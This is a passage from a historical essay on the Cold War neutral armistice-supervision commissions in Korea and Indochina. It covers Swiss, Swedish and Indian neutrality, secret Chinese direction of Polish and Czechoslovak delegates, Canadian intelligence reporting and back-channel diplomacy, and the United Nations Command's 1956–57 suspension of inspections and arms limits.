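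The statement had little force. In November 1952 Petitpierre had told the envoy not to give the Americans the impression that Switzerland would pull out if they ignored its wishes, because it did not intend to. The Americans did expressly recognise Swiss neutrality in June 1953, in a reply about the prisoner commission. The Swiss government accepted both Korean missions on 13 June without waiting for China to answer a note on the same subject, so at that point only one side had clearly endorsed its claim to serve both.

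Four weeks later, when the government had already decided, the ministry's legal service concluded that Switzerland could not join the supervisory commission without South Korea's consent.

### Switzerland stays to protect its neutrality

The Swiss had expected a short assignment, but by the end of 1954 it had cost them nearly five million francs, and the inspections were achieving little. The United States and South Korea would have been glad to see the commission dissolved as early as the summer of 1954, and for that reason the Swiss felt they couldn't leave.

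Zala and colleagues explain why the United States had an interest in ending the NNSC. Washington was considering reinforcing its forces in South Korea, and the commission, if it still existed, would have had to record a breach of the armistice by the UNC. In March 1955 the Swiss observer at the United Nations reported that Washington was again trying to get Switzerland and Sweden to take the blame for ending the commission. He thought leaving had become much more dangerous politically than staying.

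So Switzerland, which had hesitated to join because of its neutrality, stayed on to prove that it was neutral. In 1959 Petitpierre gave another reason for staying. If the Swiss had left when the UN Command abandoned the arms limits in 1957, he said, communist propaganda could have presented Switzerland and Sweden as key witnesses that the UN side had breached the armistice.

This policy was a sensible way to protect the country's reputation, but it had little to do with impartial inspection. The Swiss cared more about whom their departure would please than about whether the commission was useful. The policy did at least show that the UNC could not simply dismiss its own nominees. The Swiss could also be strict with the Americans. In 1970 the head of their delegation found American guards at Panmunjom carrying automatic rifles, which the rules there did not allow, and insisted that they go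 back to their old weapons. Four years later, his successor refused to pay an official visit to an apparently North Korean tunnel in the southern half of the Demilitarised Zone. He would go only unofficially, because the northern nominees had always opposed such checks. His caution about his status meant passing up a chance to inspect evidence as a member of the commission.

### Why Sweden did not simply leave

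Sweden worried less than Switzerland about its legal position, and in June 1953 it accepted a seat on the prisoner commission without the reservations that delayed the Swiss. It also tired of the supervisory commission sooner, or at least said so more openly. By April 1954, according to Jonsson, the Swedish general Paul Mohn strongly favoured abolishing it. That December, Sweden's ambassador told a UN committee that his country might reconsider its part unless the Korean question was settled soon. He complained that a small country had to supply many qualified people for a task they could not carry out.

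The United States wanted the commission gone because it hindered rearmament, while Sweden wanted to stop wasting officers on it. If Sweden withdrew, an outsider could not easily tell whether it had done so for its own reasons or to please Washington. Sweden and Switzerland both feared that leaving on American terms would damage their relations with communist countries, above all China and the Soviet Union, so they resisted American pressure and sought a smaller commission instead. In April 1955 Sweden proposed abolishing the fixed teams and keeping only an office to analyse the two sides' reports. Switzerland supported the idea, though more cautiously.

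In June 1956 the UNC forced the teams out of the South at a few hours' notice. Real, the Swiss delegate, thought this fell below the minimum of international courtesy and formally protested. He had already persuaded the commission to seek a withdrawal both sides could accept, arguing that Switzerland held its mandate equally from each. The Poles and Czechoslovaks also criticised the UNC. The Swedish member, on his government's instructions, said nothing critical in the commission.

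His silence may have been a favour to the Americans. But Sweden had also been trying for more than a year to get rid of these teams, and that March it had proposed withdrawing them temporarily, so it had little reason to quarrel over how the UNC had done what it wanted. Real declined to say whether the suspension was legal. He thought the commission had no authority to decide this and not enough evidence to judge the UNC's justification.

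That excuse was weaker a year later, when the UNC announced that it would no longer observe paragraph 13(d), because the announcement left nothing to investigate. Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted the commission to condemn the decision as a violation. Sweden and Switzerland replied that the matter lay outside the commission's mandate and that a neutral body could not act on it unless its members were united. Sweden and Switzerland may have been right about the mandate, but their answer spared the side that had nominated them.

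Ban argues that Swiss and Swedish neutrality grew much weaker over time because the commission had a one-sided structure and depended on the UNC. The 1957 case fits this argument well, but Real's protest fits less well because he objected even though he relied on the UNC for transport and supplies.

### India between China, Moscow and Washington

India had never promised to have no opinions. In 1950 it supported the UN's call for North Korea to withdraw, but sent no combat troops. *Peacekeeping and foreign policy* quotes Krishna Menon as saying at the 1961 Geneva conference on Laos that the three commission members represented "different points of view, and ideologies, or alignments that exist in the world". By this account, India was on the commission to represent a third point of view, much as Canada and Poland represented theirs, rather than to judge between them.

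Thakur compares the delegations' votes with their governments' foreign policies. One of his periods, 1959 to 1962, covers both the start of Hanoi's campaign in the South and the violent phase of the dispute between India and China. India's votes in that period are hard to interpret, because India had a new reason to distrust China, Hanoi's main Asian ally, just as the North's misconduct increased.

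| Time | India's relations with the powers | What India did on the Vietnam commission | Explanation unrelated to those relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–1955 | Friendly with China | Accepted a mild report on how the North treated would-be refugees | Wanted the new settlement to hold |
| June 1962 | In a violent border dispute with China | Joined Canada in a finding against the North | The North was sending people and arms south |
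| 1963–January 1965 | Hostile to China, with American and Soviet military help | Resisted issuing the full legal report on the North, by Canada's account | Feared a split that would end the commission |
| February 1965 | Much the same | Joined Poland in a report on American bombing | Nobody disputed the bombing |
| January 1972 | Allied by treaty with Moscow and at odds with Washington | Opened an embassy in Hanoi but not in Saigon | The commission had little inspecting left to do |

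In April 1954, three months before the Geneva settlement, India and China signed an agreement containing the five principles of peaceful coexistence, which became central to Nehru's non-alignment. *Laos, North Vietnam and the Credibility of Nehru's Leadership in Asia, 1954-1962* attributes the later breakdown of their friendship to ideological clashes and diplomatic mistrust as well as the disputed territory.

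The years after 1962 help distinguish between the explanations. China defeated India in a border war that autumn, and the United States sent India weapons. If anger at China or gratitude to Washington had driven India's votes, India should have become harder on Hanoi, but Canadian officials were soon complaining of Indian obstruction. A desire for good relations with the Soviet Union, which also supported North Vietnam, fits better, because India could want that while quarrelling with China. But only the timing matches, which doesn't show that anyone in Delhi decided a case to please the Soviets.

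### Favouritism or balancing

Canada complained that India protected the North by controlling what the commission reported. Thakur cites several writers who thought the experience in Indochina had ended the close partnership between India and Canada. Saigon resented the embassy in Hanoi. The Chinese had the opposite grievance. In 1963 Zhou Enlai spoke of the Indians "with anger, contempt, and disdain", according to Mieczysław Maneli, who led the Polish delegation that year. Complaints from both sides do not prove that India was fair, because it could have wronged each side at different times.

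India's defence is that a chairman had to keep both Vietnamese governments willing to deal with the commission. Neither had to admit inspectors, and a run of findings against one of them might have led it to shut them out of its half of the country. India went slowly after the 1962 report, perhaps hoping to keep the teams in the North and preserve a channel between the two sides.

India plausibly put a commission's survival first in 1963 and 1964, but it did not always do so. In 1958 it gave Canada the vote needed to adjourn the commission in Laos. In 1972 it upgraded its mission in Hanoi but not the one in Saigon, which a government anxious to keep the Vietnam commission going would have been unlikely to do.

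Even if the defence is right, balancing is different from impartiality. Suppose the evidence proves 30 violations by the North and ten by the South. A chairman who upholds ten of each will look even-handed and keep both governments talking, but the record will omit 20 real violations by the North. India may have thought this was justified to prevent a war, but anyone relying on the findings to learn who had broken the agreement would have been misled.

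### Could a neutral member have stayed impartial?

On the NNSC, an honest vote could produce an unfair result. Suppose each side commits 30 violations that the evidence proves, and Switzerland and Sweden vote to uphold all 60. Poland and Czechoslovakia also uphold the UNC's 30, which pass unanimously, but reject the North's 30, which fail two to two. The official record then shows 30 violations by the UNC and none by the North, even though Switzerland and Sweden judged every case correctly.

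In August 1952, the Swiss foreign ministry warned that the commission might look like an accuser of the United Nations alone. The Swiss could have balanced the record only by voting against charges they believed were true. They already had to side with Sweden because their abstentions helped the North. Before the first head of the Swiss delegation left home, officials advised him not to work too closely with the Swedes. After six months, he reported that he had not always been able to be truly neutral.

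India's difficulty was different. When Canada and Poland disagreed, India had the deciding vote, so it could carry a true finding against either side. But that also made it responsible for the outcome, which affected its relations with China, the Soviet Union and the United States. India therefore cast deciding votes despite interests that would normally lead a judge to step aside.

Impartiality was still possible. India's record on the prisoner commission and in the 1962 report shows that it could vote against either side. But unless outsiders could read the evidence themselves, they could not tell whether India had voted on the evidence or because of its quarrel with China. India's best defence against a charge of bias would have been to publish the Legal Committee's full report.

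## Whose instructions the delegations followed, and what they passed on

A vote shows which side a delegation helped, but not why. A Polish officer who voted with the northern side may have believed its case, or a Chinese officer may have told him the day before what to say. The delegations also gathered intelligence for their own governments and carried messages between enemies. Taking orders, gathering intelligence and carrying messages need to be judged separately, because a delegate could do any one of them without the others.

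### Twice a week with the Chinese command

The clearest evidence of orders comes from records in the Czech foreign ministry's archive, found by Tomáš Smetánka, a former Czech ambassador to South Korea. They cover some fifty secret meetings that Polish and Czechoslovak members of the NNSC held with Chinese and North Korean officers between September 1953 and June 1954. Smetánka's paper, in *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace* (Hays and Polišenská, 2018), puts the full number in the commission's first year at about 100, or roughly two a week. A Chinese officer usually opened by explaining the situation, then told the Poles and Czechoslovaks what line to take in the commission the next day.

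The minutes show that the mobile team's late departure for Uiju airfield in October 1953 was a delaying tactic, as the Swiss delegate Rihner had suspected. On the day the UNC asked for the inspection, the Chinese officer Bi Ti Lun told the meeting, "We need to gain time," and proposed a fight in the commission over whether to send the team at all. A week later, a Czechoslovak delegate on the supervisory commission complained that the hosts had wasted the delay. He said they had had more than 46 hours, enough to empty the airfield of everything except bombed-out planes. Bi thanked him for the criticism.

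The instructions extended to small matters. General František Bureš, who led the Czechoslovak delegation, asked how his men in the South should handle their growing number of social invitations, and learned that the Poles and Czechoslovaks had to accept or refuse each one together. When a distraught Czechoslovak officer who knew about the meetings attempted suicide, American doctors treated him. The Chinese feared he would talk and, according to a Czechoslovak report, recommended moving him even if he did not survive, or silencing him by other means.

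The Poles and Czechoslovaks also made some judgments of their own. In February 1954 their Chinese and North Korean colleagues told them that the North was importing factories for national defence and that the enemy must not find out. The Polish delegate concluded that the inspection teams had been too eager in the South, because the UNC's nominees could now demand equally thorough checks in the North.

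Smetánka quotes another Czech writer, Alex Švamberk, who argues that the Swedes and Swiss stood up for the Americans in much the same way. Their votes on the prison camps in 1953 fit that view, but both governments resisted American pressure to leave the commission. In their first year, the Poles and Czechoslovaks mostly limited their criticism to how well the Chinese and North Koreans were carrying out a shared plan.

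### How orders produced an agreed report

On 15 April 1954, Sweden and Switzerland warned that they might leave the commission. At the first secret meeting after their notes arrived, the Chinese officer told the Poles and Czechoslovaks to stop obstructing inspections and give the other two members no pretext to leave. This change of approach was tactical, as in June a Chinese officer still described the Americans as the main target and the Swedes and Swiss as people to attack "from the flank".

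Zhou Enlai then called the generals to Beijing for a conference on 26 and 27 August. He admitted the truce could survive without the NNSC, but he wanted to keep the commission so that the Americans would take the blame if it collapsed. He told the Poles and Czechoslovaks to keep it busy, so that nobody could call it useless, and to get on better with the Swedes and Swiss, who were bored in the North and needed better living conditions. He also wanted a friendlier tone with the Americans, and recalled that one of them had asked the North Korean foreign minister at Geneva to pour him some water.

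In September the four delegations produced their first joint report, on troop rotation and the exchange of material, according to the historian Prokop Tomek, another contributor to Hays and Polišenská. They had failed to agree on such reports in their first months. The membership and voting rules had not changed since then, but Chinese policy had. The earlier deadlock was therefore at least partly a choice, since a government that controls half a commission's votes can order delegations to agree as easily as to obstruct.

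This was only one report, and its subject was easier to agree on than an accusation of smuggling. The four signatures may have meant little more than that the teams' counts matched what each side had chosen to declare. An outsider would have been wrong to take the report as a sign of better inspection, because Zhou had ordered better relations, not more access to northern ports. When a delegation votes on instructions, neither its agreement nor its objection is good evidence of the facts.

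Schreiber writes that Moscow at first told the Polish delegation in Vietnam to act as though it were neutral, and Canadians found the first Polish commissioner friendly and cooperative. *Ciphergram No. 7237* shows that by 1963 the Poles were helping Hanoi keep the commission inactive.

Chinese control over the Korean commission did not last either. After China and the Soviet Union fell out in the early 1960s, Czechoslovak delegates cautiously began refusing to present the northern side's accusations against the UN forces. Tomek also describes how little the North Koreans trusted their own nominees. The North Koreans hid a plague outbreak from these delegates in 1958, and a mine they had laid illegally in the Demilitarised Zone seriously wounded a Polish delegate.

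### What Ottawa asked of its delegates

Canada's delegates took their instructions from their own government, which told them in a letter of 28 July 1954 to keep friendly governments informed but not to let them direct Canada's decisions. The letter asked the delegates for "judicial impartiality" while assuming that they would bring a Western outlook to the work. *The Untold Story* (Virdee, 2009), a thesis on Canadian foreign intelligence, quotes the letter at length.

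Sherwood Lett, the first Canadian commissioner in Vietnam, received orders that August that were harder to reconcile. According to Schreiber, Lester Pearson, the foreign minister, wanted Lett to help keep the peace, but also to encourage strong non-communist governments in Asia and a regional defence organisation against communism. The Geneva settlement promised elections that the communists would probably have won, so Lett might not be able to serve all these aims at once.

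Instructions like these let Canada help the United States without taking orders from it. When American advisers began arriving in numbers, Canadian delegates argued that the agreement capped foreign troops without specifying their nationality, so Americans could replace the 150,000 French soldiers who had left. That reading would have let the United States send an army to Vietnam under an agreement meant to keep new forces out. Yet Canada also voted for findings against South Vietnam when the evidence was clear. The Poles in Korea could hardly have voted for findings against the northern side without Chinese permission.

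Serving on a commission could also change a delegate's views. Kelly argues in *Six mois à Hanoi* that months in Vietnam in 1954 and 1955 shaped the pro-American views that the diplomat Marcel Cadieux held a decade later as the senior official in Canada's foreign ministry.

The claim that India took American orders is much weaker. Chodorek (1963), a Polish official in Hanoi, reported to Warsaw in November 1963 that Ha Van Lau, a North Vietnamese officer, had accused the Indian delegate of working under the Americans. The report shows what North Vietnamese officials were telling their allies, but the accusation fits badly with Canadian complaints from the same period that India was holding up a report on northern subversion.

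### Canadian reports to Washington

Canada offered to share intelligence before it had accepted its seats in Indochina. Its ambassador told the State Department in July 1954 that the delegations would pass on what they learned in the field. Pearson warned that Canada might reconsider if the Americans discussed this in public. Virdee, relying largely on the historian James Eayrs, adds that Pearson assured Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Canadian officers had secret orders to observe military preparations in Viet Minh territory whenever they could.

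The Canadians wrote their reports in a form that they could show to Britain, Australia, New Zealand, France and the United States, and marked anything more sensitive for Canadian eyes only. The material was of three kinds:

- discussions inside the commissions, which could warn Washington of coming criticism
- living conditions and politics in North Vietnam, where the United States had no embassy
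- military observations, such as the enlargement of an airfield at Pakse in Laos

In May 1956 Washington also asked what the commission knew about Chinese, Czech and East German military technicians arriving in the North. When the CIA asked to question returning Canadians, the senior official in the foreign ministry refused. There were exceptions, though, and a CIA officer later visited Ottawa regularly to talk to returnees.

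How much the Americans gained is hard to judge. The historian Douglas Ross, whom Virdee cites, considers the intelligence marginal, because northern officials staged the teams' visits and an observer could learn more from a May Day parade. Virdee replies that the Canadians could at least enter the North and photograph bomb damage, bridges and storage sites. Alje Vennema, who headed the Canadian medical services in South Vietnam, recalled that members of the delegation in Hanoi photographed oil tanks while American aircraft bombed them.

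Inspectors are supposed to count guns at a port, and they normally tell their own governments what they saw. But an inspector who secretly promises his findings to one side's main ally is taking part in the war, even if he has photographed only what was in plain view. His photographs of bombed oil tanks, for example, could help that ally plan its next raid.

Newspapers began reporting the arrangement in 1965. NZPA-Reuter's *I.C.C. Canadians Allegedly Spied*, from May 1967, describes journalist Gerald Clark's charge that Canadian officers were passing information to American intelligence agencies. The Canadian government replied that its delegates did no clandestine work or spying. The denial may have been true of their methods, but it did not address whether they passed information on.

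Blair Seaborn, the Canadian commissioner in Vietnam in the mid-1960s, told Virdee that the Poles knew perfectly well what the Canadians were doing. If so, Hanoi probably knew too, since the Poles were coordinating with its leaders. Hanoi had other reasons to keep inspectors away from its arms and soldiers, so Canadian reporting can't explain all its restrictions, but the reporting gave Hanoi a legitimate reason for some of them.

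### The other delegations

American officials accused the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors of spying in South Korea. Both delegations had the opportunity. Tomek writes that the Czechoslovaks could meet American soldiers every day and visit their bases, and Bureš shopped heavily in American military stores. But the minutes that Smetánka quotes show China directing the delegations on votes, delays and what to conceal in the North. They don't show the delegations spying on the UNC.

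Better evidence of intelligence work comes from much later, when the Czechoslovak delegation was serving as a substitute embassy to South Korea and sending Prague regular reports on the country's politics, economy and armed forces. A directive of 20 June 1974 assigned it intelligence work alongside its official duties and required it to work with the Polish delegation and the Czechoslovak embassy in Pyongyang. This does not prove that Czechoslovak inspectors were spying at Pusan in 1953.

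The Poles and Czechoslovaks also watched their hosts. Margaret Gnoinska, a historian who has worked in the Polish archives, writes in Hays and Polišenská that the Soviet Union relied on them for news of North Korea, where its own diplomats could not move freely.

| Delegation | Documented | Alleged or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Indochina | Promised intelligence to Washington and reported to several allies | Clandestine methods, which Ottawa denied |
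| Poland, Indochina | Agreed its line with Hanoi and the Soviet ambassador | Collected information on the South for Moscow, by Seaborn's account |
| Poland, Korea | Passed information about North Korea to the Soviet Union | Spied on UNC forces in the 1950s |
| Czechoslovakia, Korea | Reported on South Korea's armed forces and had an intelligence task by 1974 | Spied on UNC forces in the 1950s |
| Sweden and Switzerland, Korea | Reported to their own governments | Secret reporting to the Americans |
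| India, Vietnam | Ran the secretariat that handled the commission's reports | Took American orders, by Hanoi's account |

Chinese officers clearly expected their enemy, the United Nations Command, to learn whatever the Swedes and Swiss saw. This did not require spying, because the Command received every team's report through the Military Armistice Commission.

### Seaborn in Hanoi

Seaborn also carried messages for the United States, which had no diplomats in Hanoi. His commission work took him there, and in 1964 Washington used him, with the Canadian government's approval, to reach North Vietnam's leaders. According to Schreiber, the Americans first wanted Seaborn to find out what Hanoi was aiming for in the war, and later gave him peace offers to deliver along with thinly veiled threats of heavier bombing.

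No settlement followed. After the Pentagon Papers, the American government's secret history of the war, became public, critics accused Canada of abusing its place on the commission. Schreiber thinks North Vietnam resented a commission member bringing American threats. That is plausible, but Seaborn's visits continued until June 1965, months after North Vietnam had sent the inspectors away, so it was apparently still willing to listen to him.

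### Lewandowski and "Marigold"

Poland tried next. Its leaders feared that the American escalation of March 1965 would make a local conflict grow (Słowiak, 2025). In 1966 Janusz Lewandowski, the head of the Polish delegation in Saigon, began talking to the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, through their Italian colleague, Giovanni D'Orlandi. The Americans code-named the contacts "Marigold".

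Lewandowski took the American position to Hanoi in November and reported back that North Vietnam would talk. He had put the American terms into ten points in his own words. Washington accepted them as a basis for a meeting in Warsaw, but said that several were open to interpretation. American aircraft bombed targets around Hanoi on 2, 4, 13 and 14 December. North Vietnam broke off the contact, and the American ambassador in Warsaw, John Gronouski, never met his North Vietnamese counterpart.

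Historians disagree about what Hanoi would have conceded, but Lewandowski brought Hanoi and Washington close to a direct meeting, which the commission's reports had never done. North Vietnam's leaders would speak frankly to him because he was a communist diplomat. For the same reason, the Americans had reason to wonder whether he was describing Hanoi's position or what Warsaw hoped for.

### The *Pueblo*

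On 23 January 1968, North Korean patrol boats seized the USS *Pueblo*, an intelligence ship with 83 men on board. One died in the attack, and North Korea held the others for eleven months. Gronouski and other American ambassadors asked communist governments to help, partly because Poland and Czechoslovakia sat on the NNSC. The United States had long dismissed the commission as useless for supervising weapons, but now hoped it could serve as an intermediary.

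North Korea wanted to deal with the Americans alone, and Poland declined to mediate. But Gnoinska writes that General Wacław Czyżewski, the head of the Polish delegation, was apparently the contact who helped arrange direct talks between Rear Admiral John Victor Smith and the North Korean general Pak Chung Kuk. The talks continued until December, when North Korea released the crew.

Tomek credits both the Polish and the Czechoslovak delegations with a positive role. Gnoinska is more cautious, because neither delegation had any influence over North Korean decisions. Smith and Pak were also already the two sides' senior officers on the MAC, so they could have met without Czyżewski. At most, he probably made it easier to begin private talks. The Poles received updates on the crisis and copies of the prisoners' forced confessions, which they passed to the Soviets, so in this case the same delegation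 was both carrying messages and collecting intelligence.

### What the channels cost

A good messenger needs access to both sides and has to repeat what they say accurately, but he doesn't have to be impartial. Close ties to one side can even help him do the job. Because Canada was an American ally, Hanoi could assume that Seaborn was bringing a real American message. For the same reason, Hanoi would have been foolish to rely on him to judge its own conduct.

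Carrying messages therefore makes inspection harder. If a commissioner delivers a threat to bomb a country and asks the next day to visit one of its ports, his hosts may well suspect that he is looking for targets. Secret reporting to an ally gives them grounds for that suspicion. A messenger who wants to keep both sides talking may also hesitate to find against either of them.

In these three cases, carrying messages probably did little immediate harm, because the commissions had little inspection left to lose. The Poles and Hanoi were already keeping the Vietnam commission inactive when Seaborn began his visits, and its teams had left the North before Lewandowski's talks. The NNSC had had no inspectors at the Korean ports for more than eleven years when the *Pueblo* crisis began. Even a small chance of ending the war in Vietnam was worth more than another report that neither side would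 obey. A commission whose inspectors still had regular access would have risked much more by letting its members carry messages.

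## How inspection in Korea was stopped and members were expelled

The NNSC could still carry messages in 1968 because both sides had let it continue after its inspections ended. Paragraph 62 of the armistice kept the agreement in force until the two sides replaced it, so neither could lawfully withdraw from it unilaterally. But each side controlled its own territory and could stop supervision there without leaving the armistice.

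| Date | Who acted | What ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1956 | UNC | Inspection in the South, and then in the North too | Arms limits, and reports on troops and arms |
| June 1957 | UNC | Its observance of paragraph 13(d) and its reports on arms | The ceasefire and reports on troops |
| From March 1991 | North Korea | Its cooperation in the MAC | The ceasefire and all four NNSC delegations |
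| April 1993 | North Korea | The Czechoslovak delegation's presence | The ceasefire and three delegations |
| February 1995 | North Korea | The Polish delegation's presence in the North | The ceasefire, and the Swedes and Swiss in the South |

### Pressure on the commission, 1954–1956

In 1954 the South Korean government complained that the commission could not inspect the North and that rearmament there would upset the balance of power. Jonsson writes that the whole National Assembly supported the government. By 1956 militants around President Syngman Rhee were threatening new demonstrations against the inspection teams. Real thought the Americans found this pressure hard to resist because they had accused the northern side of systematically breaking the armistice.

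On 31 January 1955 the American commander of the UNC proposed abolishing the commission and cancelling the limits on troops and weapons. He wanted the United States to go ahead even if the fifteen other countries that had fought for South Korea disagreed. The US Army supported him, but the Defense Department objected to a unilateral step on political and legal grounds.

Washington hoped Sweden and Switzerland would provide a way out. An early 1955 plan in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* called for the UNC to spend about two weeks in the MAC discussing the two countries' preferred option, which was to dissolve the commission and give the MAC its remaining work. If the northern side refused, the Americans would consider keeping no more than two inspection teams, based in the Demilitarised Zone.

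The plan needed the consent of governments that wanted different things. Sweden and Switzerland were tired of the work but would not leave on American terms. Poland and Czechoslovakia would accept a smaller commission only within the terms of the armistice, and the northern side wanted the commission to stay. The commission shrank to six fixed teams, but the parties never agreed to dissolve it.

### From the announcement to the withdrawal

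On 9 April 1956 China proposed a conference on Korean unification, the withdrawal of foreign troops and the commission's difficulties. Britain replied on 28 May on behalf of the sixteen countries on the UNC side, in a note printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1956). The sixteen saw no use in a conference. They also fully supported Swedish and Swiss proposals to withdraw the teams, a position that soon proved awkward.

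The State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions* describes the American plan. Once Britain had delivered the note, the UNC was to call a MAC meeting and announce that the suspension would take effect in about a week. General Gard did so on 31 May, saying the UNC would "provisionally suspend" the rules on the commission's operations in its territory for as long as the northern side "continues in default". The commission had three teams left in the South, at Inchon, Pusan and Kunsan.

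This wording let the UNC stop inspection without denouncing the armistice. The UNC still promised to observe the arms limits and to report its own arrivals and departures of troops and equipment. The Swedish foreign minister seemed "almost relieved" when the American ambassador told him about the plan, according to a second State Department circular telegram.

The other members of the commission were at first ready to obey, but Real persuaded them to seek a negotiated withdrawal instead. On 5 June all four wrote to the MAC that they would withdraw the teams provisionally, without changing the commission's legal status. They added that they should accept "a unilateral appeal having the character of an ultimatum" only in extreme need.

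This compromise nearly worked. On 7 June the northern side agreed to a temporary withdrawal to the Demilitarised Zone, but insisted that the commission keep the right to send out mobile teams, which the northern side had itself refused to honour since February 1954. Gard rejected this condition, and the two sides failed to agree.

Gard had good reason to refuse, because the northern side could have used mobile inspections to bring Polish and Czechoslovak officers back to the South while keeping the Swedes and Swiss away from its own airfields. But his refusal annoyed American allies. According to a third State Department circular telegram, Britain complained that the sixteen had just endorsed the arrangement Gard rejected, in which the teams withdrew but could return when needed. American officials answered that Sweden had since dropped this proposal and Switzerland had never supported it.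 Privately, they blamed a drafting mistake in the British note. France thought the decision hasty, and the Netherlands thought Washington had not tried hard enough to reach agreement, but the Americans refused to delay.

Charles Runyon, a State Department lawyer, agreed with the critics. In *Memorandum From Charles Runyon of the Office of the Assistant Legal Adviser*, written later that month, he said the United States had thrown away chances of an agreed withdrawal by being inflexible, when each side could have reserved its position on special inspections.

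Gard's final order arrived on the evening of 8 June and took effect the next day. The commission met around midnight and voted unanimously to recall every team, including the three in the North. The UNC had no authority over the northern ports, but the commission claimed to treat both sides equally and could hardly go on inspecting only one of them. The last 16 people left the South on 9 June, and the northern teams were back at Panmunjom by the 12th.

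Real expected the provisional suspension to become permanent because of the conditions the UNC had set for lifting it. The two sides also no longer agreed on what the commission was allowed to do. The northern side maintained that the commission still had some powers outside the Demilitarised Zone, while the UNC forbade it to do anything in the South. Real wanted the commission to ask the MAC for a ruling on its status, but the Poles and Czechoslovaks opposed him and the Swedes would not support him.

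### Whether the suspension was lawful

Paragraph 61 of the armistice required the commanders of both sides to agree to any amendment, and paragraph 62 kept every clause in force until they agreed to change it or a political settlement replaced it. Jonsson concludes that the suspension violated both paragraphs. In an August 1956 report to the United Nations, summarised by the Office of the Historian, the UNC called the suspension a "remedial step" by one party to a contract after the other had failed to comply. On this reasoning, the UNC had left the text unchanged and stopped performing part of it until the northern side performed its own part.

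This argument is serious, because without some such remedy a side that keeps an agreement would have to go on admitting inspectors while its rival shut them out. But the UNC had made the accusation, judged it and imposed the penalty, and the evenly split MAC could not settle the matter. Defense Department lawyers had suggested asking the International Court of Justice for an opinion. Runyon was wary of taking the two departments' disagreement there because he thought the court might well criticise American actions.

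Even if one side may judge a breach for itself, its response should be proportionate. The UNC stopped inspection in the South because the northern side had frustrated it in the North, so the response matched the breach fairly closely. What the UNC did a year later was less clearly proportionate.

### The northern build-up and the missing evidence

By 1956 North Korea had a large air force. Papers Past's *Arms Inspection In Korea*, a New Zealand newspaper editorial of 5 June that year, gives it about 600 aircraft, 400 of them jets, and some 30 airstrips. A year later, Time's *The End of 13D* reported more than 500 jet fighters and 25 airfields. The airfields broke no rule, since the UNC had given up its demand for limits on them in 1952. The jets broke the rule that combat aircraft could only be replaced one for one. Time's claim that North Korea had no jets when the war ended is doubtful,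 since inspectors saw fighters at Uiju in October 1953, but one-for-one replacement could not have turned even a few dozen jets into 500.

The State and Defense departments both believed that the northern side had broken paragraph 13(d), but they struggled to prove it to anyone else. In the State Department's *Record of a Meeting, Department of State, Washington, January 18, 1957* (1957), its officials said the evidence was not in a form that would convince the Swiss, the Swedes, the United Nations or the countries that had sent troops alongside the United States. The Defense Department promised to give top priority to assembling a better case. It had still not delivered one when the State Department was preparing for a National Security Council meeting that spring, according to a paper held by the National Security Archive.

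Secrecy may have been part of the problem. According to the New Zealand editorial, the evidence came from radar and other intelligence, which governments are usually reluctant to publish. An inspection report from a northern airfield would have been easier to show to allies, but the commission had never agreed on one.

### The wish for nuclear weapons

Cost was another reason for ending the arms limit, besides the northern jets. In September 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told State Department officials that the entire question was one of reducing costs. The United States was spending about $1.25 billion a year in Korea. American commanders hoped that giving their own troops nuclear-capable weapons would allow cuts to the South Korean army, which American aid supported.

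Radford also said that removing the inspectors had been only the first step and that suspending paragraph 13(d) was the logical second, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, Washington, September 11, 1956* (1956). His remarks support the historian Kim Bo-Young's view, cited by Jonsson, that the UNC stopped inspection to prepare for modern weapons. But Radford was not speaking for the whole government, since Walter Robertson, the State Department's senior official for the Far East, objected that Washington had told the United Nations something quite different only a month earlier.

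Robertson and others hoped to interpret paragraph 13(d) broadly instead of suspending it. They argued that a new fighter could replace an obsolete one because "the same type" did not have to mean the identical model. Runyon accepted this reading in June 1956, but warned that the United States would violate the armistice unless it applied the paragraph conscientiously and reported everything it brought in.

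Nuclear weapons were much harder to fit under this reading. Radford himself said that the paragraph ruled out anything but equivalent equipment. After the September discussion, lawyers from the two departments identified three problem weapons: the 280 mm gun, the Honest John rocket and the Nike missile. All three could use either atomic or conventional warheads. In November the State Department's legal adviser, Herman Phleger, said that the gun and the Honest John would violate the paragraph even if the government interpreted it liberally, according to the department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Washington, November 28, 1956* (1956).

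Radford refused to approve a joint instruction to the UNC commander unless it included these two weapons, according to the State Department's *Disagreement with Defense on Action with Respect to Paragraph 13(d)*. The State Department would not agree to include them. It expected most people to see their arrival as a violation of the armistice and did not think these particular weapons were worth the accusation, according to another copy of the same memorandum, published by the National Security Archive (1956).

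### The end of paragraph 13(d)

By May 1957 American officials were preparing to openly stop observing the paragraph. The State Department's *Record of a Meeting, Department of State, Washington, May 16, 1957* (1957) shows diplomats from Britain, Canada and Australia asking for detailed public proof of northern violations. The Canadian also asked whether the two sides could renegotiate the paragraph. Robertson called this unthinkable because, in his view, the northern side had already broken most of the existing agreement. The officials also discussed whether the UNC should keep reporting its weapons to the NNSC. A Defense Department lawyer warned that doing so would give the northern side material for propaganda.

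The National Security Council discussed the question on 13 June. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, agreed that the government should announce the change, but he opposed sending the 280 mm gun and the Honest John. He said the weapons would cause resentment throughout Asia and the savings were too small to justify this. The plan would save $127 million over four years, or about $32 million a year, while assistance to South Korea cost $600 million a year. Radford now gave a different main reason for sending the weapons, which was to protect some 60,000 American troops whom an invading army might overrun before a nuclear counterattack could stop it.

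The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 326th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that President Eisenhower favoured jets that could carry nuclear weapons. He pointed out that the government would not have to tell anybody about them unless it also sent the gun and the Honest John, which were too conspicuous to hide. Radford did not want to report the new weapons to the MAC either. These remarks show why ending the reports mattered, because after the inspectors left, the UNC's own declarations had been the commission's only regular source of information about arms entering the South.

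On 21 June General H. L. Litzenberg told the MAC that the UNC no longer considered itself bound by the limits in paragraph 13(d). This would last "until such time as the relative military balance has been restored" and the northern side had shown it was willing to comply. According to the Office of the Historian, the northern general Jung Kook Rok accused the Americans of trying to wreck the armistice and turn the South into a base for atomic war. On 29 June the UNC said it would permanently stop reporting replacements of combat material. It also temporarily stopped its reports on troops.

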